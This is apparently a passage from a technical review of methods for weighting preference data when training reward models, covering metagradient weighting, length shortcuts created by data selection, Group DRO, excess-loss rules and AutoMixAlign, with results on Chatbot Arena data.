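$$w_i = \log\left(1+\exp\left(\phi(z_i)^\top\psi+\psi_0\right)\right)$$

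The vector $\phi(z_i)$ joins the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses and has 4,608 numbers. The formula therefore has only 4,609 parameters to learn, $\psi$ and $\psi_0$, however large the dataset is, and it can weight pairs that were not in the training data. Because it adds separate contributions from the prompt and the responses, it can lower the weight of all maths pairs, or of all pairs with a certain kind of chosen response, but it can do little to single out that kind of response in maths.

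### Results on Arena data

The main training set has 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the base model is Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. One target, STEM, has 6,796 maths, science and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or checked for correctness, and another 6,796 held out for testing. The other target, Expert, has 3,000 difficult Arena prompts and 547 test pairs.

Driss and colleagues compared weighting with three methods that score every pair and keep only the highest-scoring ones. One uses influence functions, another (TracIn) uses gradient similarity at saved points in training, and the third (TRAK) uses compressed gradients with a correction for overlap between pairs. Weighting reached a STEM test loss of 0.578. TRAK had the lowest loss of the other three, 0.619, and did best when it kept 90% of the data. In a separate experiment on domain adaptation, weighting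 lowered the STEM test loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

On STEM, the unweighted models' loss was only slightly below 0.693, the loss of a model that scores both responses in every pair equally. The results also report loss rather than accuracy. Weighting can lower the loss by making the model less confident on pairs it ranks wrongly, without changing any rankings, so it is unclear what share of pairs the model ranks correctly only after weighting.

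The other experiments test weighting on poor or unfamiliar data:

- **Bots.** Adding 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity could raise the Expert test loss, especially when there were few human pairs. Weighting restored performance in almost every mixture, and the bot pairs' weights fell as it proceeded.
- **Synthetic labels.** Gemini 3 Flash relabelled Arena pairs and agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. Without weighting, 45,000 human labels alone beat a mixture of those labels and 110,000 from Gemini. With weighting, the mixture gave the best result.
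- **Larger models.** Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also lowered the loss of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The embedding formula, learned with 45,000 Arena pairs, still helped on the full set.
- **Scarce target data.** With a fixed number of STEM pairs, the best use was to keep 250 as the target and add the rest to the training data.

Weights can also be learned from a target other than a loss on pairs. Arena records which language model wrote each response, so the researchers chose weights to make the language models' average rewards match their ranking by human votes. Over nine splits that held out different language models, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective worked worse than ordinary training. But a ranking target, like RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, may reward recognising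 the style of strong language models.

Repeated updates can also overfit the target. In some Expert experiments, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the target loss.

### Selection can create a length cue

The three selection methods did badly when they kept only a small part of the data. Driss and colleagues counted how often the chosen response was the shorter one in the pairs each method kept.

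| Method | Shorter response chosen, 10% kept | STEM test loss, 10% kept | Shorter response chosen, 90% kept | STEM test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 41.7% | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 41.3% | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 40.1% | 0.619 |

The shorter response was chosen in 40.3% of all pairs and in 39.9% of a random tenth of them. Selection by TracIn therefore turned a moderate cue for longer responses into a strong cue for shorter ones. Ignoring the few pairs of equal length, the best fixed bonus would change from 0.39 for the longer response to 1.42 for the shorter one. The labels did not change, so a selection method can create a shortcut that the full set of pairs did not contain.

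The count doesn't prove that length caused the high losses. Influence functions produced a much weaker length cue than TracIn but a slightly higher loss, so something else must have contributed. To keep the number of training steps equal, the researchers also repeated each kept pair about ten times, which could have made the models overconfident. They ran each selection only once, and they acknowledge that they audited the selected data and not the trained models' reliance on length.

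The audit also leaves out the learned weights. Calculating the share of total weight given to pairs with a shorter chosen response would show whether weighting creates a similar cue.

### A theorem about small label errors

Driss and colleagues also prove that weighting can remove a bias that fine-tuning on the target set cannot. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $n'$ the number of target examples. For any $n' \geq 4$, any fraction $\alpha$ below one half and any error size $\delta > 0$, they construct a problem in which no training label is wrong by more than $\delta$ and

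$$\lim_{n\to\infty} R_{\text{weighting}} = 0, \qquad \lim_{n\to\infty} R_{\text{fine-tuning}} \geq c_{n'}\,\delta^2 > 0$$

$R$ is the expected squared error on new target examples. Fine-tuning means training first on all the data, or a random fraction $\alpha$ of it, and then on the target set.

In one construction, the right answer depends on one feature. Half of the training labels are exact, and the others are too high or too low by $\delta$, depending on the sign of an irrelevant feature. Averaging over more data doesn't remove this error, so the model learns to use the irrelevant feature. The target set has fewer examples than the model has parameters, which is too few to correct the error directly but enough to identify a subset of the training data that gives good predictions.

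The proof makes strong assumptions. It covers linear regression with squared error, rather than a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, and allows only weights of zero or one. It assumes that the search finds the subset with the lowest target loss, which metagradient updates may not do. The target labels must be exact, and the training data must contain a large group of examples without the bias. If the longer response is preferred in every maths pair, reweighting cannot create a maths pair in which the shorter one is preferred.

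The guaranteed advantage can also be tiny. One valid value of the constant is $c_{n'} = 1/[2\pi(1+n')^2]$, which is 0.0064 for four target examples and 0.000016 for 100. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) presents a related result for DPO, in which ideal weights recover the solution for clean labels, but those weights depend on noise rates that are unknown in practice.

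### Weighting the domain with the highest loss

Learning one weight per domain is simpler. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an efficient way to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst, a method known as Group DRO:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

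$L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and $q_g$ is the group's weight. Training alternates between increasing the weights of groups with high losses and taking a training step on the weighted loss.

One test of Group DRO used photographs of birds in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Each group was a combination of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land. With a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy on the worst group was 84.6% with Group DRO and 21.3% with ordinary training. Without a strong penalty, a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no group with a high loss for Group DRO to act on. Group DRO and ordinary training did equally badly on a dataset of faces when the penalty was not strong. Reward models are trained briefly, which may have a similar effect to the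 penalty.

Wrong labels can also cause a high loss. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes a test with three domains, one of which had 20% of its labels flipped. Group DRO ended up training only on that domain. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to discard the examples with the highest losses. Like filtering with a biased reward model, this could remove the cue-opposed pairs.

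In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give more weight to examples that resemble a reference set in which the spurious cue fails, comparing only examples with the same label. Their method doesn't use the loss to set these weights, but it still needs some clean validation examples labelled by group.

### Excess loss

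Subtracting a good model's loss from the current model's loss separates noisy data from data that the current model could still learn. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used this difference, called the excess loss, to choose domain weights for pretraining. It compared a small model with a reference model of the same size and gave more weight to the domains where the excess loss was highest. A domain can have a low excess loss because it is easy, so both models do well, or because it is noisy, so both do badly.

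*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses gradients and an approximate Hessian to estimate how far the current loss is from its minimum. In image experiments where one task had many wrong labels, this method protected accuracy on the clean tasks, while loss-based methods gave the noisy task too much weight.

The table compares the two rules on three invented subsets of preference data. The weights start equal, the step size is 1, and the losses stay fixed for ten updates.

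| Subset | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss | Weight, highest-loss rule | Weight, excess-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cue gives away every label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 30% of labels flipped at random | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 88% | 10% |
| Clean but only partly learned | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 12% | 83% |

The excess-loss rule solves the problem of noise. Both rules give little weight to the subset with the cue, but only because the model already uses that cue. If the model stopped using it, the subset's loss would rise towards 0.69, and both rules would give the subset more weight until the model used the cue again. The excess-loss rule doesn't prevent this, because a reference model trained on the same subset would have learned the same shortcut.

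### Grouping by source or by cue

The choice of groups matters, as the maths and chat example shows. With ordinary training, the loss is 0.37 on maths and 0.31 on chat, because the chat pairs keep the model from relying on length as much as would help on maths. Minimising the higher of the two losses, with the same small penalty on large weights as before, raises maths's share of the training weight from 50% to 56%, so the model relies more on length. The excess-loss rule, averaged over each subset, gives the same result here, since separate models trained on maths and on chat would reach equal losses.

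| Training rule | Quality weight, $a$ | Length weight, $b$ | Misjudges cue-opposed pairs with a gap below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Highest loss, grouped by subset | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Highest loss, grouped by subset and by which response is longer | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Grouping examples by source doesn't require knowing about a shortcut in advance, but it can strengthen one. Splitting the chat data by which response is longer weakens the length shortcut instead, because the pairs in which length points to the wrong response become a separate group with a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues define their groups this way, but someone must first identify the shortcut.

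### AutoMixAlign

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, apply excess loss to preference data grouped by source. They first train a separate specialist model on each dataset and record its loss on every pair. They then train one general model to match the specialists:

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

$D_i$ is a dataset, $\theta_i$ is its specialist model, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on pair $z$. The inner maximum, called clipping, removes a pair's contribution once the general model's loss on it is as low as the specialist's.

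The reweighting version draws the same number of pairs from each dataset, on average, and multiplies each dataset's excess loss by a weight that grows when this loss is high. The resampling version uses the weights as the probabilities of drawing a pair from each dataset, so it uses less computation on datasets with little weight. Both versions mix a small uniform share into the weights so that no dataset's weight falls to zero.

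The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Chatbot Arena, coding and safety data. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure helpfulness, MBPP and HumanEval measure coding, and Toxigen gives the share of responses that are not toxic.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
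| Safety data only | 29.0 | 6.7 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 100.0 | 47.0 |
| All data pooled | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Equal share from each dataset | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Equal share, with clipping | 42.5 | 13.9 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 99.8 | 52.1 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |

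Both versions had higher averages than pooling or equal shares, but only part of the gain came from adaptive weighting. Clipping alone raised the average for equal shares by 7.1 points, and adapting the shares added another 1.1 points. Corrado and colleagues explain that the general model overfits the coding data without clipping.

The effect of safety data on coding depended on how the datasets were mixed. Adding safety data to the Arena and coding data raised the MBPP score from 37.8 to 50.0 with pooling but lowered it from 36.3 to 27.7 with equal shares. HumanEval scores changed in the same directions. These changes are weak evidence that a shortcut spread or was corrected, because adding a dataset also reduces the share of the others and each score comes from a single model.

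Toxigen also cannot reveal a shortcut based on refusals, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. The safety specialist might have such a shortcut, and the general model would then learn to match the specialist's loss. The results are for language models trained with DPO. Corrado and colleagues suggest using the method for reward models but have not tested it on them.

Domain weights may also depend on scale. When Xie and colleagues increased the size of the small model they used to choose pretraining weights, the weights shifted towards a different collection of web text. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that DoReMi's weights fluctuated widely during training, and that the relative importance of some domains reversed with ten times as much data.

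### Domains missing from the target

All these methods need clean data to define success. Metagradient weighting uses a separate target set, while AutoMixAlign in effect treats each training dataset as its own target, including any cues in its labels. Even a clean target does not guarantee good weights. He and colleagues tested a method that chose task weights using clean validation data, and noisy training labels still caused a large drop in performance.

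The model can get worse on a domain missing from the target without this affecting the learned weights. In the invented example, the update for the chat target raises the loss on maths pairs from 0.37 to 0.44. Further updates that move the model's weight on length towards zero would move the maths loss towards 0.69, because the model uses only length to rank those pairs. Losing that shortcut might be desirable, but the method would also discard a useful feature if only the missing domain needed it.

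Another theorem from Driss and colleagues shows that this loss can occur even when every training label is correct. The right answer depends on two features, but the second hardly varies in the target set. Weighting can then bring the target error to zero by choosing examples that leave nearly all of the model's error in the second feature. When both features vary equally, a model trained on the subset used in their proof, a quarter of the data, has a squared error of about 0.23, compared with 0.04 for a model trained on all the data. If both features also vary equally in the target set, no subset does better than the full data.

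Their reward model experiments measure performance only in the target's domain, so a model weighted for STEM could have become worse at judging refusals or ordinary conversation. Testing it on chat and safety pairs, with separate scores for pairs where the cue favors the rejected response, would show whether it did.

A possible remedy is to use several validation sets at once. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) describes a method that does this to learn dataset weights for a reward model. It looks for weights where no validation result can improve without another getting worse. This shows the trade-offs between the included domains, but someone still has to choose the domains and decide which trade-off to accept.
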